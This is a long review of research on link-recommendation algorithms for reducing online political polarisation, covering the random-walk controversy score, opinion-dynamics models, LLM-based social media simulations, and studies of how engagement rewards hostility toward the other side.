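A hub that endorses a little-known account on the other side achieves 94% of the reduction it would get by endorsing the other side's most popular account. This makes sense because a retweet is shown to the followers of the person who retweets. If Mitt Romney retweets Barack Obama, a large Republican audience may see it, whereas hardly anyone will if one of Romney's followers does the same.

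In a star of 1,000 people, the score falls by only about 0.0005 when one ordinary user endorses the opposing hub. About 89% of the ordinary users on that user's side would have to endorse the opposing hub to match the effect of a single endorsement by their own hub.

RWC therefore gives our left-leaning user no reason to prefer a famous conservative to an obscure one. By the 2016 paper's formulas, endorsing an ordinary conservative even lowers the score slightly more than endorsing the conservative hub does. With 1,000 people in each star, the reductions are 0.00051 and 0.00046, both too small to matter.

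The user's own polarity score, which Garimella and colleagues targeted in 2017, falls noticeably. The case for recommending popular sources to ordinary people depends on that score, which the two-star theorem doesn't cover.

The theorem is also sensitive to how the model treats hubs. In the two-star model, the hub endorses nobody, so every walk that continues from it follows its one new link. If the left's hub already endorsed nine ordinary users on its own side, only a tenth of those walks would follow the new link, and the score would fall to about 0.864 instead of 0.509.

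The result does not hold under the original version of RWC, where a walk ends at the first hub it reaches and so never follows a link out of one. However often Romney retweeted Obama, the score would not change, and only links from ordinary users could lower it.

### Turning the theorem into an algorithm

Real retweet networks are more complex than two stars, but they often have a few users whom many others retweet. Garimella and colleagues therefore used the theorem as a shortcut for finding good links. Their Obamacare network had 3,132 users and nearly 10 million possible links, and calculating the effect of each one would take far too long.

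The ROV algorithm (short for "recommend opposing view") considers only links between the two sides' hubs. It calculates how much each link would lower RWC on its own and returns the k links that would lower it most. With ten hubs on each side, there are 100 pairs and two possible directions for each, so ROV checks at most 200 links. A new link changes only one column of the table of probabilities that governs the walk, so the program can update the score instead of recalculating it, which makes it between 5 and 65 times faster.

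ROV keeps the two sides and the list of hubs fixed while it adds links. It also evaluates each link separately, so it can suggest several that have much the same effect. Four of its top five suggestions for Obamacare involved Obama's account.

ROV-AP is the version that also weighs the acceptance probability. It finds the best links by working down two lists, one ranked by reduction in RWC and the other by acceptance probability. The candidates are still links between hubs, so neither algorithm recommends anything to ordinary users.

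The designers tested both on ten Twitter datasets. Eight covered a hashtag for a short period, and the other two covered the keywords "obamacare" and "guncontrol" for two years. To check the theorem, they picked hubs and ordinary users at random from each side and added 50 links of each kind: hub to hub, hub to ordinary user, and so on. Links between hubs lowered RWC the most.

They also compared ROV with a greedy method that considers every possible link. After each method had added links equal to 2% of the existing total, the greedy method had lowered RWC the most, but ROV came close and sometimes matched it. ROV-AP was next. Three methods from other research, which add links to shorten paths or to strengthen a network in general, did much worse.

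ROV-AP reduced polarisation only slightly less than ROV, and its suggestions were more believable. The accounts it paired were less famous than ROV's and tweeted about more similar things, with a word overlap of 0.073 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.054 for ROV's pairs. Nobody sent these suggestions to the account holders, so the study can't show whether a gun-control organisation would have retweeted a conservative radio host.

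### Why the scores fall whatever people think

Both of the designers' scores depend on how easily a random walk reaches the hubs, so when our user endorses one of the right's hubs, the user's polarity score moves towards the right by construction. RWC falls for a similar reason when a hub on the left endorses one on the right. Neither calculation includes anybody's opinions or feelings, so a lower score can't show that these have changed.

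A link may not mean that one user agrees with another. Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2020), in *Can Celebrities Burst Your Bubble?*, cite a survey of 316 users in which only 68% endorsed what they retweeted. A user who repeatedly retweets a conservative commentator to mock conservatives would get the same polarity score as one the commentator had persuaded. Garimella and colleagues ignored retweets with an added comment and required a minimum number of retweets, but neither step removes the problem.

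Their own data include a case where the score fell without any obvious reconciliation. They calculated RWC for each of 56 days of Venezuelan political tweets around the death of President Hugo Chávez in 2013. The score dropped on the day the government announced the death, then climbed again as the ruling party and the opposition argued about the coming election. The researchers who had collected the tweets thought the drop came from large numbers of people, including many abroad, retweeting the same news.

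The tests of ROV have the same limitation, since they use RWC to judge an algorithm designed to lower RWC. They do show that real networks are enough like star graphs for the shortcut to work, but they don't measure whether the people in those networks would become less hostile.

Structural polarisation may still be worth reducing. RWC was meant to reflect how likely a random user is to come across leading voices from the other side, and more links between hubs could well make that more likely.

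### Measures without hubs

Popular targets have an advantage only if the measure used takes hubs into account. In *RePBubLik*, Haddadan, Menghini and colleagues (2021) studied links between web pages instead of users, and imagined a reader who clicks from page to page at random. They defined a page's "bubble radius" as the average number of clicks this reader needs to get from that page to one with the opposite view, up to some maximum. Reaching any opposing page counts equally, so their algorithm picks the target of each new link arbitrarily. It chooses the link's starting page by looking for one that many readers inside the bubble soon pass through.

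Haddadan and colleagues compared their algorithm with ROV on eight networks of Wikipedia articles, Amazon books and political blogs. ROV shortened the bubbles at first, but soon stopped making progress because it kept attaching links to the same few central pages. Given enough links, even choosing the pages at random tended to match their algorithm. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because ROV was designed to lower a different score. Still, it shows that links that are nearly ideal by one structural measure can be mediocre by another.

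RWC also registers some division where there is none. *Separating Polarization from Noise* (2021) found that all eight structural measures it tested gave high scores to random networks with a density and pattern of links similar to those of real ones. Correcting each measure for the score a random network would get made it 38% to 220% better at sorting 203 networks into polarised and unpolarised ones, and this correction mattered more than the choice of measure.

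Preti, Riondato and colleagues (2025), in *DSP*, traced part of RWC's bias to the hubs. A walk that starts at a hub has already reached one on its own side, so it counts as having failed to cross. In random networks of 10,000 users, where the score should be zero, RWC averaged about 0.08. The bias is larger in small networks, or when researchers count more accounts as hubs. Preti and colleagues also noted that there is no principled way to decide how many accounts to count as hubs. Two of them, Aristides Gionis and Gianmarco De Francisci Morales, had helped to design RWC.

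Their replacement, DSP, treats every user as a possible source of information. It estimates what share of the information reaching each user comes from that user's own side and what share from the other. If the two sides are large and equal in size, DSP is half the average difference between these shares. A network where 80% of the information comes from people's own side and 20% from the other would score about 0.3, and the maximum is about 0.5. On 183 retweet networks from the 2019 Finnish election, DSP was about as good as RWC at telling polarised networks from the rest.

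Researchers can therefore detect a divided network without giving popular accounts a special role. A designer who adopted DSP would have to show again that links to the other side's most popular sources do more good than links to anyone else.

### Popular accounts that both sides follow

Elmas and colleagues suggest that a recommender could encourage celebrities who aren't strongly political to join a divisive debate, rather than connect people to the other side's leaders. They give the example of the basketball player LeBron James, whom both liberals and conservatives follow. According to research they cite, most of his conservative followers follow no other liberal source.

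Only the celebrity has to accept an unwelcome recommendation, because the followers already follow the account. Elmas and colleagues left open how many celebrities would accept. The proposal also reverses one part of the 2017 recommender, which ranks articles highly for circulating almost entirely within one side, whereas the best account here has followers divided evenly between the two sides.

They tested the idea on a network of Twitter users who had discussed the Russian protests after Boris Nemtsov's death. They looked for accounts outside the debate with many followers on both sides, and added the ones that lowered RWC most. Once both sides link to the same account, it is harder to tell from the end of a walk where it started, so the score falls. Adding the most popular accounts, regardless of how their followers were split, lowered the score for roughly the first 20 and then stopped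 helping, while adding accounts that were both popular and balanced continued to lower it. The score still fell in a simulation where 80% of the followers abandoned the celebrities for speaking up.

This is another reduction by construction, and Elmas and colleagues admitted that they didn't know what a given fall in RWC means in real life, so they looked at a real case. In May 2019, Turkey's electoral council ordered a rerun of the Istanbul election, which the opposition's candidate had narrowly won. Many celebrities criticised the decision on Twitter, and most of them had rarely or never discussed politics there before.

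The researchers read 679 replies to these celebrities and judged 434 supportive and 178 negative, so the tweets had reached some people on the other side. Only two replies came from people who seemed to belong to neither camp but agreed with the celebrity on this issue. Twelve contained a threat or a promise to unfollow. The replies showed little sign of persuasion or backfire, but they are a poor guide to what the majority of readers, who didn't reply, thought. Of 82 hostile accounts that were still active when the researchers checked, 55 seemed to exist only to spread pro-government material. The celebrities had taken the opposition's side, so this wasn't really a test of neutral figures.

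*Embedding-aware Polarization Management in Signed Networks* (2026) applies a similar idea without celebrities. A signed network records hostile links as well as friendly ones. The method finds pairs of sharply divided communities and looks for users in a "gray zone", who are close to both communities and about equally close to each. It then connects the communities through these users rather than directly.

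### Recommending links after RWC

*Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, a survey of the field by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), still presents reducing RWC as a standard goal when adding links. One of the methods it lists, "high-degree bridging", also favours hubs. For each pair of opposing accounts, it multiplies their numbers of links, then joins the pairs with the highest products.

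This simple rule ignores the direction of the endorsement, which is the most important part of the two-star result. In a star of 1,000 people, the hub has 999 links and an ordinary user has one, so the product is 999 whichever endorses the other. By the 2016 formulas, RWC falls by about 0.385 if the hub endorses the ordinary user, but by only about 0.0005 if the ordinary user endorses the hub. A designer who follows the rule could easily recommend the link in the direction that barely reduces RWC.

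Other researchers have chosen different goals. *Fast Computation and Optimization for Opinion-Based Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (2026) gives a method for adding the links that most reduce the combined total of opinion spread and disagreement between connected people. In this model, the benefit of a link grows with the difference between the opinions of the two people it connects, and popularity doesn't enter the calculation directly. *Quantifying and Minimizing Perception Gap in Social Networks* (2025) proposes adding links to correct people's mistaken impressions of what others think.

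Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026) used three measures in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*: the standard deviation of people's opinions, the average distance of those opinions from neutral, and the number of separate pieces the network breaks into. If everyone held the same extreme view, for example, the standard deviation would be zero but the average distance from neutral would be large.

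In simulations, recommending people with similar opinions led to a wider spread of views, while recommending people with mutual friends broke the network into more pieces and opinion across the whole population leaned to one side. Using several measures revealed this difference, which a single score could have hidden.

*Polarisation and Influence in Online Social Networks* (Mihaila, 2026), a small study for a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, suggests that changing the links in a network may have little effect on opinions. Mihaila generated 350 artificial networks of 400 users each, removed 30% of the links in each network and added the same number of recommended ones. The new links were chosen either by an ordinary method or by a version that gave extra weight to links between people who disagreed or belonged to different communities.

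The simulated users then influenced each other for ten rounds. When they moved towards the average view of their contacts, the extra weight on diversity changed their average distance from a neutral opinion by 0.003 to 0.025, out of a maximum of 0.5. When they listened only to people who roughly agreed with them, favouring links between people who disagreed made polarisation slightly worse.

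## Models of how opinions move after contact with an opposing source

In Mihaila's simulations, the effect of a new link depended on how users responded to the person at the other end. This is true in general, because a link only shows a user a message, and a rule of influence determines whether and how the message changes the user's opinion. Under some rules, a recommendation from the other side moves the user closer to that side. Under others, it has no effect or moves the user further away.

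### Three rules of influence

Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, review the rules that researchers have tried. The simplest is averaging. In the DeGroot model, people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of their own view and the views they hear. Take a right-leaning user at 0.4, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), who gives a new source 10% of the weight. This weight is the step size:

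new opinion = 0.4 + 0.1 × (source's opinion − 0.4)

A moderate left-leaning source at −0.2 moves the user to 0.34. A partisan one at −0.9 moves the user to 0.27, more than twice as far, because the pull grows with the distance between the user and the source.

A user who kept reading only the partisan source would eventually reach −0.9, which is hard to believe. The Friedkin-Johnsen model avoids this by giving each person a fixed inner opinion that always keeps some weight. If the user's inner opinion of 0.4 gets 90% of the weight and the source gets 10%, the user moves to 0.27 and stays there however often they read the source.

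In bounded confidence models, people average their opinions only with those close enough to their own. With a distance limit of 1, the moderate source, 0.6 away, still moves the user to 0.34, but the partisan source, 1.3 away, has no effect.

Under repulsion, people move away from opinions that are far from their own. In a version by Jager and Amblard (2005), the size of the move also grows with the distance. If repulsion starts at a distance of 1, the partisan source, which is 1.3 away, moves the user from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.1 × 1.3 = 0.53. The wider gap makes the next move larger, and the user reaches the end of the scale after four exposures.

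| Rule | After the moderate source | After the partisan source |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Bounded confidence, limit of 1 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Repulsion beyond 1 | 0.34 | 0.53 |

The rules differ only in their predictions for the partisan source, which is the better choice under averaging and the worse one under repulsion. A designer who doesn't know how users will react therefore risks choosing the worse source. The moderate source does more good overall once about 27% of users move away from the partisan source and the rest average. If people start to resist at a distance of 0.5, however, even the moderate source repels the user, pushing them to 0.46.

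### Extremity, popularity and reach

None of these rules includes the source's popularity, but popularity could increase the step size by making the user more likely to take the source seriously. With the step size doubled to 0.2, contact with the partisan source would move the user to 0.14 under averaging, or to 0.66 under repulsion. The source's distance from the user determines whether the user moves toward or away from it, so a source's extremity can matter more than its popularity. Popularity would change the direction only if it also made users more tolerant of distant views.

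The order of recommendations matters too. After seven exposures to the moderate source, the user in the example would be at about 0.09. The partisan source would then be slightly less than 1 away and would attract the user instead of repelling them.

A hub reaches thousands of people at once, and they won't all react the same way. Suppose a platform recommends one left-leaning hub to 10,000 right-leaning users whose opinions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and users are repelled by any source more than 1 away from their own opinion. A partisan hub at −0.9 would attract the 1,000 users below 0.1 and repel the other 9,000, while a moderate hub at −0.2 would attract 8,000 and repel 2,000. A platform that recommended many small sources would also make some bad choices, but each would affect far fewer people.

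Hubs also differ from ordinary contacts because they don't adjust to their audience. When two ordinary users at 0.4 and −0.2 each move a tenth of the way towards the other, they end up at 0.34 and −0.14, and their midpoint stays at 0.1. A famous commentator can't do this with thousands of readers, so modellers often give leaders and media outlets fixed opinions, and only the audience moves. Starnini and colleagues explain that these fixed sources can keep a population permanently divided, even if everyone else averages their opinions, because they keep drawing people towards different positions.

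Experiments provide better evidence that people move towards the opinions they see than that they move away from them, which is called repulsion. Starnini and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which Takács and colleagues showed people opinions at various distances from their own. Participants tended to move towards what they saw, and neither a large distance nor dislike of the source reliably caused repulsion. A 2024 follow-up found weak evidence of repulsion, but only when people both disagreed strongly and differed in ideology. Recommending a partisan from the other side would often create this combination.

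Many people may not change their opinions at all. In a 2015 experiment by Chacoma and Zanette, participants most often kept their opinion, and their response depended on differences in confidence, not on the distance between opinions. This counts against simple models in which people are influenced only by opinions within a certain distance of their own, although a later experiment on wealth redistribution found that people converged more with peers who seemed close to them.

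### What happens when a platform filters links

Chitra and Musco used the Friedkin-Johnsen model to study the opposite of a cross-side recommender. They added a "network administrator" to represent the platform's algorithm. In each round, users average their opinions until the opinions settle. The administrator then strengthens some links and weakens others to reduce disagreement between connected people, on the assumption that users engage more with content they agree with. The administrator must keep the total strength of each user's links the same, and a parameter ε caps the overall change to the network.

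Chitra and Musco tested this on 556 Reddit users who posted about politics and 548 Twitter users who discussed the 2013 Delhi election, estimating opinions from the tone of their posts. With ε at 0.5, which allows a change about half the size of the original link strengths, polarisation rose about 700-fold on Reddit and 60-fold on Twitter. The increases are this large partly because the users started close to agreement. The polarisation measure can't exceed the number of users, so a 700-fold rise means polarisation among the 556 Reddit users started at about 0.8 or less. The administrator's strategy failed on Reddit when ε was below 0.7, because disagreement between linked users rose along with polarisation.

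A simpler network helps to explain this sensitivity. Suppose there are two equal camps with inner opinions of +1 and −1, and everyone has a links to their own camp and b links to the other. The camps settle at +y and −y. Someone in the first camp averages their inner opinion with a friends at y and b contacts at −y:

y = (1 + ay − by) / (1 + a + b), which gives y = 1 / (1 + 2b)

The number of like-minded friends does not affect where opinions settle. With no contacts in the other camp, people stay at 1. With one contact each they settle at 0.33, and with five at 0.09. Chitra and Musco proved that large random networks with two camps behave in much the same way, and called the result "fragile consensus". Their measure of polarisation squares the opinions, so cutting everyone's cross-camp contacts from five to one multiplies polarisation by about 13.

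This result is encouraging for a recommender, because the first few contacts between the two sides bring most of the benefit and the people involved don't need to be famous. But it assumes that people average their opinions with those they encounter, so every contact brings them closer together.

Chitra and Musco also limited the damage from filtering by adding a penalty for concentrating strength on a few links, which made the administrator spread its changes over many. Polarisation then rose by at most 4%, whatever the value of ε. Disagreement between linked users, which the administrator was trying to reduce, rose by at most 5%, so the platform would have given up little.

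### When exposure heals division and when it worsens it

Araújo (2026), in *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model*, tested similar feeds under different rules of influence. A multiplex model has more than one layer of contact. In this one, 200 simulated people each meet their neighbours in physical space and see ten others online, and any attention they give to the online contacts is taken from their neighbours.

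When modelled people averaged their opinions with similar ones and ignored the rest, random online contact reduced the number of separate opinion clusters. Among people who rarely moved around, the number fell from about seven to about 3.5 when they gave 20% to 30% of their attention to random online contacts. A feed that favoured similar opinions instead preserved the divisions and hid them from users.

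Araújo then added repulsion. People still averaged with anyone less than 0.3 away, but they ignored opinions between 0.3 and 0.9 away and moved away from anything further. Under these settings, the moderate source in the worked example would have no effect and the partisan one would repel the user. Araújo compared three feeds, with 60% of attention online, and measured the variance of opinions, which can be at most 1:

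| Feed | Final variance |
|---|---|
| Favours similar opinions | 0.66 |
| Favours opinions about 0.8 away | 0.89 |
| Ignores opinions | 0.98 |

The feed that had reduced division under the old rule produced the most division under the new one. The filter bubble had partly protected people by hiding opinions that would have pushed their own views further away.

The similarity feed delays the move to the extremes but doesn't prevent it. Once people have split into camps at +0.6 and −0.6, the other camp supplies half of the neutral feed but only 0.8% of the similarity feed. In a simplified version of the model with all attention online, the camps reach the ends of the scale after about 1.3 units of model time with the neutral feed and about 508 with the similarity feed. The full simulations stopped after 80 units, too early for the similarity feed to have this effect at that rate.

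The neutral feed pushed people towards extreme opinions without sorting them into like-minded groups. A structural measure such as RWC could therefore give a low score even when issue polarisation was close to its maximum.

Influential accounts weren't responsible for the reversal. Araújo had given a few people far more influence than others, but the feeds came out in the same order when everyone had equal influence. In both versions, a person's influence was unrelated to their opinion, so the model leaves out the case that matters most for recommending popular sources, in which the most influential accounts are also unusually extreme.

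Araújo suggests that repulsion could explain why some participants in Bail and colleagues' Twitter experiment moved away from the other side, but didn't fit the model to any data. The evidence Araújo cites for repulsion comes from a study of teenagers' taste in clothes, which is very different from partisan politics. Researchers could test the idea more directly by measuring how distant a view each participant will tolerate, then checking whether this predicts who moves towards an opposing source and who moves away.

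### Simulated users that read the posts

All these models represent a person as little more than a number on a scale, so they can't show someone finding one conservative article persuasive and another insulting. Some researchers have therefore used language models to simulate users with assigned characters, who choose what to like, share or comment on.

Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues (2023) describe an early example in *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*. They based 500 characters on Twitter users in the American National Election Studies, and had GPT-3.5 play them for one simulated day using real news from 1 July 2020. They compared a feed of popular posts from followed accounts, a feed of popular posts from anyone, and a bridging feed, which ranked each post by its likes from the party opposed to its author. An automatic tool scored how rude or unreasonable the conversation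 was.

| Feed | Toxicity | Comments across party lines |
|---|---|---|
| Popular posts from followed accounts | 0.09 | 5.5% |
| Popular posts from anyone | 0.13 | 15% |
| Bridging | 0.07 | 66.5% |

Showing popular posts from anyone brought more contact between the parties, but also nearly 50% more toxicity. Characters replied to posts that upset them, and the replies pushed those posts further up the feed. The bridging feed also uses popularity, but counts approval from the other party. The 2017 recommender's exclusivity ranking does nearly the opposite, favouring articles that hardly anyone on the reader's side has shared.

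The increase in cross-party comments is partly a result of the bridging feed's design, since it selects posts that the other party already likes. The fall in toxicity is more informative, but GPT-3.5's training had made it more polite than real social media users. Törnberg and colleagues hadn't yet asked people to judge the conversations, and one simulated day was too short to show whether users would learn to exploit the ranking.

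*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reports less encouraging results from a longer simulation, in which GPT-4o-mini played 500 characters over 10,000 steps. At each step, one character could post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Feeds contained five posts from followed accounts and five popular posts from strangers. Only about 8% of follows crossed party lines, and the most-followed tenth of users had 75% to 80% of all followers.

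They then tried six changes, in forms more extreme than a real platform would adopt. One showed characters more posts by strangers from the other party, especially strong partisans. This had little effect on any outcome because characters still engaged mainly with their own side. Another hid follower and repost counts. Characters became more willing to follow people, apparently because they had been using the counts to screen out unimportant accounts, but they still preferred their own party. Making heavily reposted content less visible cut the largest following from about 203 to 132, but again did not bring the parties closer.

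Ranking strangers' posts by signs of empathy and reasoning did slightly better. The share of follows that crossed party lines rose from about 8% to 13%, and strong partisans lost some of their advantage in attracting attention. But attention became more concentrated on a few posts, and the improvement in follows is uncertain because one of the five baseline runs also reached 13%.

Simulations like these can show how thousands of small choices form a network, which is difficult to study by changing one person's feed. They also let researchers try designs that a platform would refuse to test. But neither study measured whether contact changed anyone's opinions or feelings. Larooij and Törnberg also caution that their results are a starting point for research, since language models carry social biases and are hard to check against real behaviour.

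In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) tested the appeal of famous sources more directly. They inserted two reliable news posts into feeds of 40 posts and, for some of their 13,835 simulated users, replaced the news outlet's name with a celebrity's. This raised engagement with news from 0.23 to 0.35 actions per step, mostly through more reposts and follows. Showing four posts from news outlets raised it to 0.36, and moving the original two to the top of the feed raised it to 1.62.

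The effect of a post's position in the feed is probably exaggerated, because a language model processes the whole feed as one long text and tends to give more weight to the beginning. In the unaltered feeds, 70% of engagement went to the first three posts.

Li and colleagues could compare their simulation with a human experiment only for the extra news posts, and knew of no comparable human test of celebrity names. In the human experiment, which added news to people's YouTube recommendations, each additional percentage point of news in the recommendations raised news's share of viewing by 1.36 points. In the simulation, the corresponding rise in news's share of engagement was 1.33 points with two extra posts and 1.11 with four. The simulated users had an age, a gender and an education but no political party, so the simulation can't show whether a conservative would share an article because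 a famous liberal had posted it.

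## What popularity selects for on social media

Li and colleagues tested whether a famous name makes simulated users engage with a news story, but the effect of a recommender that favours popular sources also depends on what those sources publish. The 2017 recommender treats widely retweeted accounts as authorities and widely retweeted articles as probably good. Studies of real users give little support to either assumption. Political posts tend to get more shares when they mention the other party, and the size of a news site's audience is almost unrelated to its reliability.

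### Four meanings of "popular"

Discussions of "popular" or "authoritative" sources often fail to distinguish between having many followers, getting many shares, having expertise and being trusted on both political sides. In a debate on health care, a senator might have three million followers, an unknown blogger might get 40,000 retweets for one joke, and a health economist might have 900 followers. A regional newspaper might have a modest audience of Democrats and Republicans who trust it.

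A recommender that uses only retweet data can find the blogger's joke, and the senator if enough people retweet her regularly, but it can't identify the economist's expertise. It would probably rank the newspaper's articles low, because the exclusivity measure penalises articles that both sides share.

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites research showing that sources of misinformation on Facebook get disproportionate engagement for their follower counts. Ranking sources by engagement would therefore favour them more than ranking by followers would.

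### What people share

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.73 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted in each post the words that referred to the opposing side, including politicians' names and labels such as "leftist" or "right-wing". They then estimated how each extra word of this kind was related to the number of shares, allowing for the account's follower count and for links, pictures and videos.

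Posts got about 67% more shares for each word they contained about the other side. The increase was 41% for news outlets and 99% for members of Congress. Words about the author's own side made no clear difference, and each negative emotional word was associated with only 14% more shares.

Counting words can't distinguish an insult from a news report. One of the most shared liberal posts in the data, with 82,886 shares, simply announced that President Trump had been impeached. Still, the reactions suggest that hostility was part of the appeal, since each additional word about the other side was associated with more than twice as many "angry" reactions on Facebook. The study was correlational, and most of its data came from 2016 to 2020, when liberals had reason to mention Trump. But the result didn't depend on famous names, because general labels for the other side had an even larger association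 with sharing.

Popular political content has often been hostile, but later research has found exceptions. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examined partisan accounts around the attempt to assassinate Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race in July 2024. Hostility to the other side was normally the best predictor of engagement, but solidarity with one's own side became much more important immediately after each side's leadership came under threat. An exploratory analysis in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) found that hostile and antidemocratic posts on X got no more engagement than moderate political posts.

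Politicians' most popular posts are more hostile than their posts overall. In *Partisanship on social media*, Yu, Casas and Wojcieszak found that American politicians mostly promoted their own party but also frequently attacked the other. Ordinary users engaged more with the attacks, regardless of how many followers the politician had.

Whether a platform recommends an account or its most popular post affects what users see. Suppose a senator writes eight posts praising her party, which get 1,000 shares each, and two attacking the other party, which get 2,000 each. Someone who follows her sees mostly praise, but someone who is sent her most shared post sees an attack. The evidence is therefore stronger against recommending popular posts than against recommending popular accounts. But account popularity can also reward attacks, because the endorsement graph counts retweets instead of followers.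 An account can become a high-degree node by regularly attacking the other side.

### What the ranking algorithm adds

The number of shares a post gets also depends on how many people the platform shows it to. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about all these tweets in random order.

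The algorithm's selection contained 0.24 standard deviations more partisan hostility. Among political tweets, the writers' anger was 0.75 standard deviations higher. Users also said the algorithm's tweets made them feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own. These feelings were reactions to individual tweets, so they may not last.

When the researchers re-ranked the tweets by users' stated preferences, hostility fell, almost entirely because users saw fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Putting the less hostile tweet first when users valued two equally greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

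Other audits of the same platform are less negative. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) followed 243 users in late 2023 and found that the algorithmic feed contained less news than the chronological one, but the news was less extreme and slightly more reliable. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) cites studies that found that the algorithm promoted centrist content to partisan users. These results can be true even if the algorithm also favours angrier political tweets, since news articles are only a small part of what people post about politics. An experiment with 4,965 users in 2023, which Nature Asia summarises, found that the algorithm showed more posts by political activists and demoted traditional news outlets.

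*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the algorithm promotes what users care about. In September and October 2024, the researchers surveyed 715 American X users about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts these users followed and from their For You feeds, and a language model identified the values each post expressed.

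For each user, the researchers compared the order of the user's values with the order in which those values appeared in posts. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Posts from followed accounts fitted users' values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts had an average correlation of −0.15 with users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

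Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain much of the mismatch. Users mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but their replies were less consistent with those values, and Democrats tended to reply to posts that conflicted with theirs. X's code from 2023 could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a liberal replies angrily to a conservative post, the algorithm may show her more posts like it.

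The evidence for this mechanism is thin. The researchers had only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and 6.8% of engagement was replies, which would be about 65. The algorithm also promoted posts about tradition and following rules while demoting posts about caring. This general tilt could conflict with many people's values even if the algorithm learned nothing from their replies.

The study measured conflicts of values, not anger, though 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) presented the result as evidence about "ragebait". X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, gave a similar account, saying that angry replies had been the main reason people saw ragebait. He said X had since multiplied the weight of predicted replies to friends' posts by 15, and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

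The 2017 recommender avoids this problem because it uses retweets. In Epstein and colleagues' data, reposts fitted people's values better than any other kind of engagement, with a correlation of 0.41 for Democrats and 0.28 for Republicans. But a post that fits a conservative's values can still attack liberals.

### How the most shared article can be the most hostile one

When the recommender looks for a conservative article for our left-leaning user, most of the people who have retweeted the candidate articles will be conservatives. Wojcieszak, Casas and colleagues (2022) found a preference for like-minded politicians, pundits and news organisations in four years of data on 1.5 million Twitter users. An article's retweet count therefore mostly reflects what conservatives like to share with other conservatives.

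Suppose a conservative outlet's posts get 100 shares when they don't mention the other side. If each word about liberals raises shares by 67%, a post with one such word would get 167 shares and a post with three would get about 466. The recommender ranks items by popularity, so it would put the post with three first. That post became popular among conservatives, but the recommender would show it to a liberal, who belongs to the group it mentions.

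The exclusivity ranking adds to the problem. Liberals are unlikely to share an article that insults them, so such an article will have a higher ratio of conservative to liberal sharers than a fair-minded one on the same subject. The acceptance probability can't correct for this, because it depends only on the polarity scores of the user and the article. If the same people share a polite article and an abusive one, both get the same estimate.

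The Infowars headline about the Clinton recount is an example of how this could happen, because it names a leading Democrat and ridicules her side. But the argument combines results from several studies, and the size of the effect will vary. The most shared story on either side could easily be about a disaster or an election result and not be hostile to anyone.

### The case for popular sources

Recommending popular sources still has some advantages over picking at random from everything the other side publishes. Choosing articles that many people have shared filters out most spam, abandoned blogs and carelessly written posts. A well-known outlet also has more to lose from an obvious mistake than an anonymous account.

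The main argument for recommending popular sources is that they show users what the other side reads. A left-leaning user could enjoy reading an obscure moderate conservative but learn very little about the arguments most conservatives encounter. An irritating but influential article may help that user understand the other side better than an agreeable one that few people have read.

Share counts are an imperfect measure of a source's popularity because they overrepresent the people who share most. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* describes research by William Brady and colleagues, who were concerned that engagement-based feeds give too much prominence to politically extreme users, who are also much more toxic than average. The team built a feed that reduces the prominence of over-amplified accounts without judging the content of their posts. A recommender could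 apply the same principle by, for example, counting how many different conservatives regularly read a source instead of how often its keenest supporters share it.

### Audience diversity as a sign of quality

Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues (2020), in *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking*, compared popularity and the political diversity of a source's audience as possible signs of quality. They used the browsing records of 6,890 Americans between 2016 and 2019 and reliability scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites from 0 to 100 on practices such as editorial responsibility and financial transparency.

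A source's popularity was barely correlated with its reliability, as scored by NewsGuard. The correlation was 0.03 when the researchers measured popularity by visitors and 0.05 when they used page views, and neither was statistically significant.

They measured the diversity of a site's visitors by placing each visitor on a scale from 1 (strong Democrat) to 7 (strong Republican) and calculating the variance of these positions. This variance is Chitra and Musco's polarisation formula divided by the number of people. If half of a site's visitors are at 1 and half are at 7, the average is 4 and the variance is 9. If all of them are independents at 4, the average is still 4 but the variance is 0. Variance, unlike the average, therefore distinguishes a site that both sides visit from one that only centrists visit.

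Audience diversity had a correlation of 0.38 with reliability among sites with the same average partisanship, or 0.22 when frequent visitors counted for more. Diversity is a much better signal of reliability than popularity, but even the higher correlation accounts for only about 14% of the remaining variation in reliability, and many sites with mixed audiences are still unreliable.

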